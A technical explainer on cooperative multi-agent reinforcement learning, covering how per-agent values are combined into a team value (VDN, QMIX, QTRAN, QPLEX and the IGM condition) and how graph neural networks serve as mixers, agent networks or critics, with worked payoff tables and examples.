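# Graph neural networks for estimating the value of a team's joint behaviour

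## Shared rewards, joint values and message passing

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. The agents may be warehouse robots, the traffic lights of a district or the units on one side of a computer game. At every step, each agent picks its own action and the whole team receives a single number, the reward. To improve, the team needs an estimate of how much reward its combined behaviour will bring in the long run, and a way to turn that estimate into guidance for each agent. One tool for this is a graph neural network, which treats the agents as nodes of a graph, passes vectors of numbers along the edges and computes an output at every node. Those outputs can serve as one value per agent, which another function combines into an estimate for the team.

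### The team's decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes it as having n agents and a state s of the world that none of them sees directly. All agents act at once, and agent i chooses its action a_i from its own set. The state and the joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_n) determine the team's reward R(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation. Because one observation may reveal little, an agent acts on its history h_i, the record of its past actions and observations. Its policy π_i maps histories to actions, and the n policies form the joint policy π.

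The joint value is the expected discounted team reward. Discounting means that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t times its size, for some γ between 0 and 1. Write h for the histories of all agents together. Then Q^π(h, a) is the joint value when the team takes joint action a now and follows π afterwards, and V^π(h) is the joint value when π chooses the present action too. The Bellman equation ties each joint value to the ones that can follow it:

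$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^\pi(h', \pi(h'))\;\big|\;h,a\,\big]$$

Here h' is h with the new actions and observations appended. The expectation is over the possible current states given h, the possible next states, and the observations the agents may then receive. Suppose a joint action gives a reward of 2 now and leads with equal probability to a situation with value 10 or one with value 0. With γ = 0.9, its joint value is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. Q-learning, the classic method for a single agent, stores a table of such values. After every step it moves one entry slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation, with the best next action in place of π(h').

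That table is impractical for a team. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, so the table needs that many entries for every joint history, and each update has to search all of them for the best. The number of joint histories grows in the same way. If each agent can receive four observations, after one step it has 20 possible histories and the team has 20^10, about ten trillion. A neural network can replace the table and generalise between entries, but it still leaves the search over joint actions. Ten lists of five per-agent values hold only 50 numbers, and each agent can search its own list.

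### Why the team reward is a noisy teacher

The simplest way to get such lists is to let every agent run Q-learning alone, on its own history and the team reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. Amato notes that this can perform well. It can also fail to converge, because the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. Even if the teammates never changed, the team reward would be a poor signal, because an agent that acted sensibly gets a low reward whenever a teammate makes a mistake.

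Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, put a formula to this, following a 2021 analysis by Kuba and colleagues. Let ĝ_i be the estimate, from sampled play, of the direction in which agent i should shift its policy. Its variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (n-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from the other agents' exploration. If both σ² values equal 1, the variance is 10 for ten agents and 1,000 for a thousand. The amount of sampled play has to grow in proportion to keep the error constant.

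Variance only partly measures this problem, though. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a simple example with n agents that each have two actions. As n grows, the chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially, and the variance of the gradient estimate falls too. Suppose ten agents each flip a coin, and the team earns a reward only when all ten coins come up heads. On average, 1,023 trials in 1,024 yield no reward, so the estimate is nearly always zero and has little variance, but it contains almost no information.

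Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit that holds for any learner whose only feedback is the team reward. Their problem lasts one step. Each agent has two actions, one of them right, and the reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. That fraction can take only n + 1 values, so after m trials a deterministic learner can have arrived at no more than (n + 1)^m different policies. If coin flips decide which actions are right, any one fixed policy gets nine agents in ten right with probability at most e^(−0.32n). For the learner to have a fair chance, the number of policies within its reach must roughly make up for that tiny probability, which gives

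$$m \;\ge\; \frac{0.32\,n - \ln 4}{\ln(n+1)}$$

For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng give a figure on the order of 100,000 days. With its constants and logarithm included, their formula guarantees a minimum of only about 2,780 days, which is still more than seven years.

They showed that a number of trials proportional to log n can suffice when the learner sees each agent's local reward. This result assumes that each agent has a bounded number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that exploration visits every local configuration often enough. They also simulated a ring of computers that crash at random, more often when a neighbour has crashed. In this simulation, the same algorithm improved much faster with local rewards than with the team reward, although the local version is not guaranteed to reach the best team behaviour.

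The lower bound applies to any learner that sees only the team reward, whether or not it factorises the joint value. Such a learner can exploit regularities that are absent in the worst case. If agents in similar circumstances should take similar actions, experience with one agent is evidence about the others, and a network that applies the same weights to every agent can use that evidence.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

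Most current methods ease the problem through centralised training with decentralised execution, which gives the learning algorithm more information than the agents will have. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use all the agents' histories and actions, and even the hidden state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

Amato describes two main families of methods. Value factorisation learns a value q_i(h_i, a_i) for each agent, combines these values using a function called the mixer, and trains the combination to satisfy the Bellman equation. Each agent later takes the action with its own highest value, which is sound only if those actions together form the best joint action (the IGM condition). The other family trains a critic, a value estimator that may use all available information, to improve the agents' policies, and discards it after training.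 According to Amato, central critics, which use this extra information, are equivalent in theory to purely local ones under mild assumptions, and in experiments they are often no better and sometimes worse.

A graph network inside a mixer or a critic fits this scheme, but one whose messages the agents exchange while acting does not, because execution then requires working links between them. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in some systems a central entity may be infeasible or require too much communication, and let each agent train with information from only the agents on which its own value depends.

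### One round of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the standard formulation. They were predicting properties of small molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and noticed that at least eight earlier models followed one pattern. With agents in place of atoms, every agent i holds a vector x_i, which starts out as an encoding of what it has observed. Round k + 1 updates all the vectors at once:

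$$m_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_k\big(x_i^{(k)}, x_j^{(k)}, e_{ij}\big), \qquad x_i^{(k+1)} = U_k\big(x_i^{(k)}, m_i^{(k+1)}\big)$$

The function M_k computes a message from each neighbour j in the set N(i), possibly using a description e_ij of the edge. U_k then combines the sum of these messages with the agent's old vector. Training adjusts M_k and U_k, which are typically small neural networks. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, since the only requirement is that the order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result. Every node uses the same M_k and U_k, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size and shape, as Bahi (2026) observes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. A round is a step of computation, and a network typically completes all its rounds before the agents act once.

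For example, three traffic lights stand in a line, with light 2 in the middle. Each light's vector is a single number, its count of waiting cars. The starting counts are 4, 1 and 2, or a, b and c in symbols. Each message is the neighbour's number, and the update adds the messages to the light's own number.

| Light | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Round 2 in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
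| 1 | 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 2a + 2b + c |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 | 2a + 3b + 2c |
| 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 7 = 10 | a + 2b + 2c |

With a fifth car at light 1, the numbers after one round are 6, 8 and 3. The extra car has changed light 2's number but not light 3's. After two rounds the numbers are 14, 17 and 11, and the extra car has also changed light 3's number, through light 2.

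Information moves one edge per round, so after k rounds an agent's output can depend only on agents within k edges, its receptive field. With ten agents in a line, information takes nine rounds of 18 messages each to get from one end to the other. If every pair is linked, one round of 90 messages is enough. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as message passing on a fully connected graph, with learned weights on the messages.

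Information from inside the receptive field can still be lost on the way. For example, Light 3 would also have ended at 10 if the starting counts had been 6, 0 and 2. Real networks pass vectors, which hold more than a single number does, but many distant signals still have to fit into a vector of fixed size. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem, which is called over-squashing.

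### Outputs, and what relabelling does to them

After the last round, the network can produce two kinds of output. A per-node output applies the same function to each final vector separately; for a team, this could give the list of action values q_i for agent i. A whole-graph readout combines all the final vectors into one result, such as an estimate of V for the team. Summing the last column above gives a readout of 12 + 15 + 10 = 37, which no longer shows which light had the long queue. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) stresses that the readout is the only stage at which the separate node results are reduced to a single result. A readout that sums one number per agent is already a simple mixer.

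The numbering of the agents is arbitrary, and message passing respects that. Exchange the names of lights 1 and 2, leaving the road and the cars alone. The light in the middle, now called 1, still gets 15, the light now called 2 gets 12, light 3 keeps its 10, and the total is still 37. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) states the property in general. Let X be the matrix with one row of input per agent, A the matrix that records the edges, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows. A per-node function F is permutation equivariant, and a readout f is permutation invariant, if for every P

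$$F(PX,\,PAP^{\top}) = P\,F(X,A), \qquad f(PX,\,PAP^{\top}) = f(X,A)$$

Relabelling the agents relabels the per-agent outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. An ordinary network that reads the agents' observations as one list has separate weights for each place in the list, so it would have to learn from data that the order doesn't matter. Ten agents can be listed in 3,628,800 orders.

### Three graphs over the same agents

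So far "the graph" has meant the connections that carry messages. A team usually has several graphs, and their edges can differ. For example, suppose a one-way street has four traffic lights, and cars drive from light 1 to light 4. One data cable connects lights 1 and 2, and another connects lights 3 and 4. Lights 2 and 3 are close together. The team's reward falls as the queue at each light grows, and it includes a bonus for every step in which lights 2 and 3 are both green, so that cars can pass through both without stopping.

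| Graph | Meaning of an edge | Edges on this street |
|---|---|---|
| Communication graph | The two agents can exchange messages | 1–2, 3–4 |
| Influence graph | One agent's state or action affects the other's next state or reward | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 |
| Coordination graph | A payoff term depends on the agents' actions together | 2–3 |

The reward links the actions of only one pair of lights, 2 and 3, and no cable connects them. The communication graph has two disconnected parts, so no number of message-passing rounds can send information about light 2's queue to light 3. The two lights could still settle on a fixed schedule, or light 3 could react to cars as they arrive, but a network that passes messages only along the cables can't help them coordinate.

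Traffic engineering has methods that correspond to each kind of link. Classical max-pressure control uses influence, because it sets each signal from the traffic directly upstream and downstream of it. Each signal still decides independently, and *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) treats the synchronised "green wave" through closely spaced signals as an extension that needs explicit coordination. *Real-Time Network-Level Traffic Signal Control* (2023) instead builds a coordination graph, in which the cost for the whole network is a sum of one term per intersection and one per pair of neighbours. Controllers can search such a graph for a good joint action with the max-plus algorithm, which approximates an exact search but runs faster. *A Taxonomy of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2023) judges the exact search too slow for real-time use. As in a graph neural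 network, neighbours in max-plus exchange messages in rounds, but the messages are payoffs computed by a fixed rule rather than a learned one.

A coordination graph for the one-step reward can also lack edges needed to represent the joint value. No reward term on the street links the actions of lights 3 and 4. But if the road between them is nearly full, cars released by light 3 will get through only if light 4 clears some space at the same time. The benefit of turning one light green then depends on whether the other is green, and this dependence appears in Q but not in R.

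Authors use different names for these graphs, so they are easy to confuse. Syed and Bai write "state graph" for influence on the next state and keep a separate graph for rewards. In their example, heat leaks through the walls of a building, so zones that share a wall influence each other. Each controller measures only its own zone and is responsible only for its own temperature, so the observation and reward graphs have no edges between zones. *A Scalable Graph-Theoretic Distributed Framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jing, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses "coordination graph" for coupled dynamics, which the table above calls the influence graph. In its network of nine warehouses, goods flow along the edges of the coordination graph. The reward graph has the same edges reversed, because each warehouse is responsible for shortages at the ones it supplies.

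A critic or mixer used only during training can pass messages along any of these graphs or between all pairs of agents, but agents that compute their values while acting can pass them only along the communication graph.

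## What it means for per-agent values to represent a joint value

Whichever graph carries the messages, the computation ends in one list of values per agent, and a mixer combines the entries for the chosen actions into an estimate for the team. Researchers then say that the lists represent, or factorise, the joint value. That phrase covers three separate claims:

- Accuracy: for every joint action, the mixer's output equals the joint value Q.
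- IGM: if each agent takes its own best-valued action, the team takes a best joint action.
- Contribution: an agent's value measures how much that agent adds to the team's result.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a small game to show that IGM does not require accuracy. Two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and the table gives the team's payoff.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
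|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 8 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −12 | 0 |

If each of the two agents values action 0 at 1 and action 1 at 0, and the mixer adds these values, the estimates for the four joint actions are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Most of these are far from the true values, but each agent prefers action 0, so the team gets the payoff of 8.

An accurate factorisation that violates IGM is just as easy to construct. If each agent values action 0 at 0 and action 1 at 1, the mixer f(x, y) = 8 − 20x − 20y + 32xy reproduces all four payoffs exactly. But each agent prefers action 1, so the team gets 0 instead of the 8 it would get if both chose action 0.

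An agent's value can fail to reflect its contribution even when the other two claims hold. Suppose agent 1 earns the team 10 by pulling one lever and agent 2 earns it 1 by pulling another. Let agent 1 value pulling at 2, agent 2 value it at 5, and both value not pulling at 0. The mixer 5q_1 + q_2/5 gives the right total in every case, and both agents rightly prefer to pull, but the agent that contributes less has the larger value. If the mixer is a plain sum and fits exactly, the difference between an agent's values for two actions equals the change in the team's payoff when that agent switches between them. The absolute values are still arbitrary, since adding 100 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 100 from all of the other's leaves every total unchanged. Amato calls each q_i a utility rather than a value function because it does not estimate any particular expected return.

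With limited data, even the gaps can be misleading. If the data only includes cases where both agents pulled or neither did, a sum that assigns all 11 points to agent 2 fits every observation. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes additive factorisation as giving an agent credit according to how well its state and action predict the team's return. An agent can therefore get credit for a return it did not help cause.

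An agent's contribution also has more than one definition. The difference reward is the team's result minus what the result would have been if the agent had taken a default action. The Shapley value averages the agent's added value over all the subsets of teammates it could join. In a three-agent example by Garrido-Merchán where the team produces 14, the difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15, while the Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which sum to 14. A later section covers how closely learned values match such measures in experiments.

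### The IGM condition

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave IGM its name and its formal definition. They required the set of best joint actions to equal the combination of the agents' separate best actions. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly weaker version that copes with ties:

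$$\arg\max_{a_1} q_1(h_1,a_1)\times\cdots\times\arg\max_{a_n} q_n(h_n,a_n)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{a} Q(h,a)$$

Every combination of separately best actions must be a best joint action, but the team may have other best joint actions too.

In a one-step game that all agents see in full, suitable per-agent values always exist. One way to construct them is to choose a best joint action, assign 1 to each agent's action in it, and assign 0 to all other actions. This construction is useless as a learning method because it requires already knowing a best joint action.

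When agents see different things, suitable per-agent values may not exist. Suppose only agent 1 sees a coin flip, and agent 2 has to name the result. The best joint action depends on the coin, but q_2 depends only on agent 2's own history, so no q_2 is right for both heads and tails. A message from agent 1 would fix this, since q_2 could then depend on the result.

With IGM, Q-learning also doesn't have to search over all joint actions at every update. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, consider avoiding this search the main purpose of the condition. Avoiding it helps even a single agent whose action has several components, such as steering and signalling.

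### Sums and monotone mixers

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest mixer in current use. Their method, VDN, approximates the joint value by a sum:

$$Q(h,a)\approx\sum_{i=1}^n q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the reward plus the discounted sum of each agent's best next value. Because the estimate is a sum, the error signal is the same for every agent. If the team does worse than predicted, training pushes down the values of all the chosen actions equally, regardless of which agent was at fault. Over many samples, an action's value therefore settles near an average over the teammates' actions.

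QMIX replaces the sum with a function f that never falls when any of its inputs rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f_s\big(q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,q_n(h_n,a_n)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial q_i}\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) builds f as a small neural network with non-negative weights. A second network computes those weights from the state s, so f can combine the q_i differently in different states. Both networks are used only during training, and afterwards each agent keeps only its own q_i.

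Monotone mixing implies IGM for the estimate. Let a_i* be the action that agent i values most, and take any joint action a. Replace its entries by the starred actions, one agent at a time. Each replacement raises one input of f or leaves it unchanged, so the output cannot fall:

$$f(q_1(a_1),q_2(a_2),\dots)\le f(q_1(a_1^*),q_2(a_2),\dots)\le\cdots\le f(q_1(a_1^*),\dots,q_n(a_n^*))$$

No joint action therefore has a higher estimate than a*. A sum is one such f, so VDN has the same property. However, the proof only concerns the maximum of Q_tot. If the estimates are wrong, the agents will still choose the joint action with the highest estimate, which may not have the highest true Q.

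Monotone mixers can express more than sums can. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift a crate and 0 otherwise. If each robot's value is 1 for lifting and 0 for not lifting, the monotone mixer max(0, q_1 + q_2 − 1) is exact. For two agents with two options each, a sum can match Q exactly if and only if the mixed difference Q(0,0) − Q(0,1) − Q(1,0) + Q(1,1) is zero. Every sum q_1 + q_2 has a mixed difference of zero because its terms cancel. Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero, then q_1(u) = Q(u,0) and q_2(u) = Q(0,u) − Q(0,0) add up to Q in all four cells. For the crate, the mixed difference is 1, so no sum is exact. When all four cells count equally, the best sum is wrong by a quarter of the mixed difference in every cell, which is 0.25 here and 8 in the game at the start of this section, where the mixed difference is 32.

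*QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, says informally that the factorisation fails if an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The exact condition is stricter. Tao and colleagues call a joint value monotone if each agent can rank all its actions in one order that holds whatever the others do. If two of an agent's poor actions swap ranks when a teammate acts differently, no monotone mixer fits exactly, even though the best action never changes. If every agent's ranking is fixed, an exact fit exists, because each q_i can be the action's rank.

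QMIX worked well in practice despite this restriction. Rashid and colleagues tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles from a strategy game in which each agent controls one unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. QMIX learned faster than VDN and independent Q-learning and reached better final results, with the largest gains on the harder maps. Tao and colleagues suggest that such tasks suit QMIX because changing one unit's action for a single step usually has little effect on the outcome of a battle.

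### A game that no monotone mixer fits

Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. The mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 rather than 0, so no sum of per-agent values fits these rewards. The best sum under uniform sampling estimates 0.5 for every pair of choices, so neither agent prefers one choice to the other.

Nor does any monotone mixer of q_1(u_1) and q_2(u_2) fit:

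- If q_1(0) ≥ q_1(1), then with u_2 = 1 the payoff for (0,1) must be at least the payoff for (1,1), so 0 ≥ 1.
- If q_1(0) ≤ q_1(1), then with u_2 = 0 the payoff for (1,0) must be at least the payoff for (0,0), so 0 ≥ 1.

One of the two cases must hold, but both are impossible. This is true for networks of any size. Giving the mixer the state as input or passing messages about the agents' observations doesn't help, because the state and the messages are the same in all four cells. An exact fit requires a non-monotone mixer or a term that depends on both actions together, such as a payoff for the pair.

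The agents can still play this game perfectly: if both value action 0 more highly, they match every time. But fitting the payoffs does not reliably produce such values. Suppose training samples all four joint actions equally often and minimises squared error over monotone fits. Four fits tie for the lowest error. One estimates 1 for (0,0) and 1/3 for the other three cells, so the agents choose (0,0). Another estimates 0 for (1,0) and 2/3 for the rest, so the agents choose (0,1), which pays nothing. The other two are mirror images of these, so even with a perfect optimiser, two of the four best fits make the agents fail to match.

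### What a model class contains and what training finds

Son and colleagues devised a three-action game that has since become a standard test.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A), but choosing A gives the team a low reward if the partner does anything else. Under uniform sampling, the least-squares sum for each cell is its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average. Row A and column A each average −5.33, the other rows and columns average −4, and the whole table averages −4.44. The estimate for (A, A) is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.2, while each of the four cells worth 0 gets −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.6. As a result, both agents avoid A, and the team receives 0 instead of 8.

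A sum could have led the agents to the right choice with values of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, as in the smaller game above. Training does not produce these values because others fit the payoffs better. Even the best sum, with a mean squared error of 50.6, fits only slightly better than a constant estimate of −4.44, which treats all actions alike and has an error of 51.4. The learned values also depend on how often the agents try each action. If the partner plays A with probability p, an agent's average payoff is 20p − 12 for A and −12p for B or C, so A looks better only when p exceeds 3/8. Under uniform sampling, p is 1/3, so A looks worse.

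For monotone mixers, the outcome depends on which ranking of the actions the agents' values settle on.

| Estimate | (A, A) | A with B or C | No A | Mean squared error | Greedy agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | – | – |
| Best sum | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 50.6 | 0 |
| Best monotone fit with A ranked last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 35.6 | 0 |
| Best monotone fit with A ranked first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 32.0 | 8 |

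Son and colleagues trained both methods for 20,000 steps with random actions. VDN estimated −5.42 for (A, A), and its agents chose (C, B). QMIX estimated −8.08 for all five cells involving A and about 0 for the rest, so its agents also missed the payoff of 8. Son and colleagues blame the monotonicity constraint, but the last row of the table contradicts this explanation, since it shows a monotone fit that has a lower error and leads to the best joint action. Training settled on the wrong ranking. Early on, A's low average payoff probably pushes its value below those of B and C. To rank A first after that, the values have to pass through rankings whose error is above 40, and gradient descent rarely increases the error that much.

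In a slightly modified game, the monotonicity constraint itself causes the failure. Tao and colleagues change the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) to 3 and 5. Under uniform sampling, the best monotone fit then has an error of 36.2 and leads the agents to choose (C, C), with its payoff of 5. The best monotone fit that ranks (A, A) first has a higher error, 45.6, so even perfect optimisation would not lead the agents to (A, A) and its payoff of 8.

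Several methods try to secure IGM while losing less accuracy. QTRAN, from Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted estimate of Q alongside a sum of per-agent values. The sum must match Q at the agents' preferred joint action, up to a correction for partial observability, and may exceed it anywhere else. In the three-action game, QTRAN's sum was 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B), whose true payoff is −12. Although the estimate for (A, B) is far too high, the agents still choose the best joint action. Amato points out that the proofs show QTRAN's solutions satisfy IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every joint value for which IGM is possible.

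QPLEX can do that, in principle. It splits each agent's list into its highest value V_i and the shortfall A_i = q_i − V_i, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. The estimate is then

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i V_i+\sum_i \lambda_i(a)\,A_i,\qquad \lambda_i(a)>0$$

The weights λ_i may depend on the whole joint action. For the three-action game, let the V_i sum to 8 and let A_i be −1 for B and C. The weights reproduce the table exactly if they are 20 for an agent that alone chooses B or C, and 4 for each agent when both do. Amato adds that existing implementations compute the weights from the state instead of the agents' joint history, so they lose some of this generality when observations are partial.

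### Removing the monotonicity constraint

Outside such tests, agents rarely act at random throughout training. Most methods use ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent takes its best-valued action most of the time and a random one with probability ε, so the learned values affect the training data. For example, when VDN is trained on the three-action game with ε = 0.3, each agent plays its preferred action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. If both agents currently prefer A, A's average payoff is 4 and B's is −9.6, so they continue to prefer A. If both prefer B, A averages −10 and B −1.2, so they continue to avoid A. VDN can therefore settle on either outcome under the same exploration, depending on where it starts.

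Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, argue that this feedback can make the monotonicity constraint unnecessary. They study a single state with known payoffs y(a) and one best joint action. Their mixer is unrestricted, and training follows the gradient of

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_a \mu(a\mid q)\,\big(y(a)-Q_{\text{tot}}(a;q)\big)^2$$

where μ is a nearly greedy policy computed from the agents' values. They first show that under uniform sampling, infinitely many exact fits exist and some of them violate IGM. For nearly greedy sampling they assume that every agent has a unique best action at each exact fit and that the mixer responds to changes in the values that matter. Under these assumptions, they state that exact fits that satisfy IGM are stable, while those that violate it are saddle points, from which training escapes downhill.

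The claim about saddle points cannot be correct as stated. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so an exact fit gives the lowest possible loss, zero, and there is no downhill direction from it. The inverted values at the start of this section are an example. The mixer reproduces all four payoffs even though both agents prefer the wrong action, so every error is zero and so is every update. The proof also assumes that some agent can raise the payoff by switching alone. But in the three-action game with 12 in place of 8, which Hu and colleagues test, an agent that switches alone from (B, B) to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

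Their experimental results still need an explanation. With ε-greedy exploration, the unrestricted mixer learned that game's payoffs exactly and the agents chose the 12, whereas with QMIX they settled on 0. In a second game, with a best payoff of 12 and several cells worth 10, the agents again chose the 12 with the unrestricted mixer, but settled on 10 with QMIX. QPLEX's estimates were far off in both games, by hundreds in the second, but its highest-valued joint action was correct in both. Nothing pushes training away from a bad exact fit, so whatever favours good fits must act earlier, while the estimates are still wrong.

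The larger tests combine the unrestricted mixer with two other changes. Without IGM, the agents' separate best actions no longer give the maximum that Q-learning needs, so Hu and colleagues instead use the next actions the agents took. They also give the agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This combination beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. On two further maps it did no better than QMIX and learned more slowly. Removing the constraint from QMIX alone gave very poor results on one of the hardest maps, and longer ε-greedy exploration did not fix this. The two additions did not consistently improve ordinary QMIX either, so the gain seems to come from the combination.

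### Suboptimal stable points

Tao and colleagues study the same feedback in methods that keep a monotone part. They fix the agents' current greedy joint action, derive the resulting exploration policy and loss weights, and minimise the loss completely. If the fitted values give the same greedy joint action, that action is a stable point, where training can settle. The analysis assumes an "ideal QMIX" that always finds the best monotone fit. The results on the three-action game show that real training does not always find it.

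By this standard, three methods designed to overcome QMIX's limits fall short:

- Weighted QMIX gives joint actions that look inferior less weight in the loss. In some games the best joint action is not a stable point, however small that weight is.
- QPLEX keeps the best joint action once it has found it, but inferior ones can be stable too.
- ResQ, which adds a non-positive correction to a monotone estimate, has the best joint action as its only stable point. Other fits achieve the same loss there, however, so training can lose it again.

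Their own method, multi-round value factorisation, improves the joint action in steps. The first round fits the payoffs as usual. Each later round fits only the gains over the previous round's joint action, with negative gains set to zero. In the game with 8, 5 and 3, the first round selects the joint action worth 5. In the second round, the gain is 3 for (A, A) and 0 everywhere else. A monotone mixer fits these gains exactly, so the agents switch to (A, A), which is worth 8. The procedure stops when a round brings no gain.

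Two theorems support this. First, in a finite game, if every round strictly improves on the last until the best joint action appears, that action appears after finitely many rounds. Second, for ideal QMIX with little enough exploration, a joint action with the lowest payoff is never stable, unless all payoffs are equal. After clipping, every joint action that brings no gain has the lowest payoff, so by the second theorem none of them is stable.

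Ruling out bad stable choices does not guarantee an improvement, because the agents may never settle. In the matching game, if they mostly play (1,0), the best monotone fit estimates 0 for that cell and 2/3 for the other three, and the new greedy choice is (0,1). If they then mostly play (0,1), the greedy choice returns to (1,0) in the same way, so the agents alternate between two choices that give no reward. Real training updates the value estimates gradually and may avoid this cycle, but the theorem does not rule it out.

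The method did best where coordination was risky. In one test, eight predators had to catch prey in groups of at least two. With no penalty for trying alone, all methods did well. With a penalty of 5, the other methods learned to avoid catching anything, while the multi-round method still earned the highest return. It also found the best payoff in every random game with three agents and five actions, but not reliably with five agents and eight actions, where rewarding combinations are very rare. On SMAC, it had the best final win rate, or came within 0.05 of it, on six maps. QMIX did so on three, and QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX on one each, so a richer class of joint values was not an advantage in itself on these battles.

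To achieve this improvement, the method needs working communication links while the agents act, unlike VDN or QMIX. In every round after the first, each agent's values depend on the whole team's previous choice, and a joint estimate determines when the rounds stop. Tao and colleagues note that the method can also be read as several rounds of communication before each action.

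## Graph networks in the mixer, in the agents and in the critic

A graph network can help estimate the joint value by serving as the mixer, by computing the agents' own values, or by acting as a critic, which the team drops after training. The coin game from the previous section, in which agent 2 has to name the result of a coin flip that only agent 1 sees, shows how these uses differ.

| Place of the graph network | What it adds | Links needed while acting | Can agent 2 name the coin? |
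|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer | A team estimate that reflects relations between agents | No | No |
| Agents' value networks | Values that depend on other agents' histories | Yes | Yes, if messages from agent 1 reach it |
| Critic | A better-informed judgement of the policies during training | No | No |

A mixer or critic can use the coin to evaluate how well the team did. But agent 2 has to act on its own history alone, so it is right half the time, however large the mixer or critic is.

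### GraphMIX: a graph network as the mixer

Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept QMIX's agents and replaced its mixer with a graph network. They call the method GraphMIX. Each agent computes q_i from its own history, as before. In the mixer, every agent is a node with edges to all the others, and node i starts with a single number, the value of the action that agent i chose. One round of message passing turns these numbers into vectors, and the average of the vectors gives the estimate:

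$$x_i = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j\Big),\qquad Q_{\text{tot}} = c\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$$

The weights w_ij are positive and add up to 1 for each i. An attention mechanism computes them by comparing the agents' encoded histories, so node i can give most of the weight to the most relevant teammates. The small network g and the vector c have non-negative weights, which another network computes from the state, as in QMIX.

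Raising any q_j never lowers the result of any step in this calculation, so GraphMIX is a monotone mixer and its estimate satisfies IGM. But its attention weights depend on the histories and not on the actions the agents are about to take, so for any given histories and state the mixer is one fixed monotone function. It therefore cannot fit the matching game any better than QMIX can.

The graph does make the mixer independent of team size. QMIX's mixer has one input per agent, so adding an agent requires a new mixer, while g and c work for any number of nodes. Naderializadeh and colleagues used this property together with RODE, a method in which each agent first picks a role and then an action that suits that role. They trained a team of 6 against 24 enemies in StarCraft, then continued training with 8 to 12 agents against 30 enemies. The larger teams' win rates rose within a million further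 steps.

GraphMIX has a second output, which divides the team reward r among the agents. A softmax over the node vectors, which yields positive numbers that sum to 1, gives agent i a share α_i. The agent then also learns from a loss of its own:

$$\big(\alpha_i r+\gamma\max_{a'}q_i(h_i',a')-q_i(h_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

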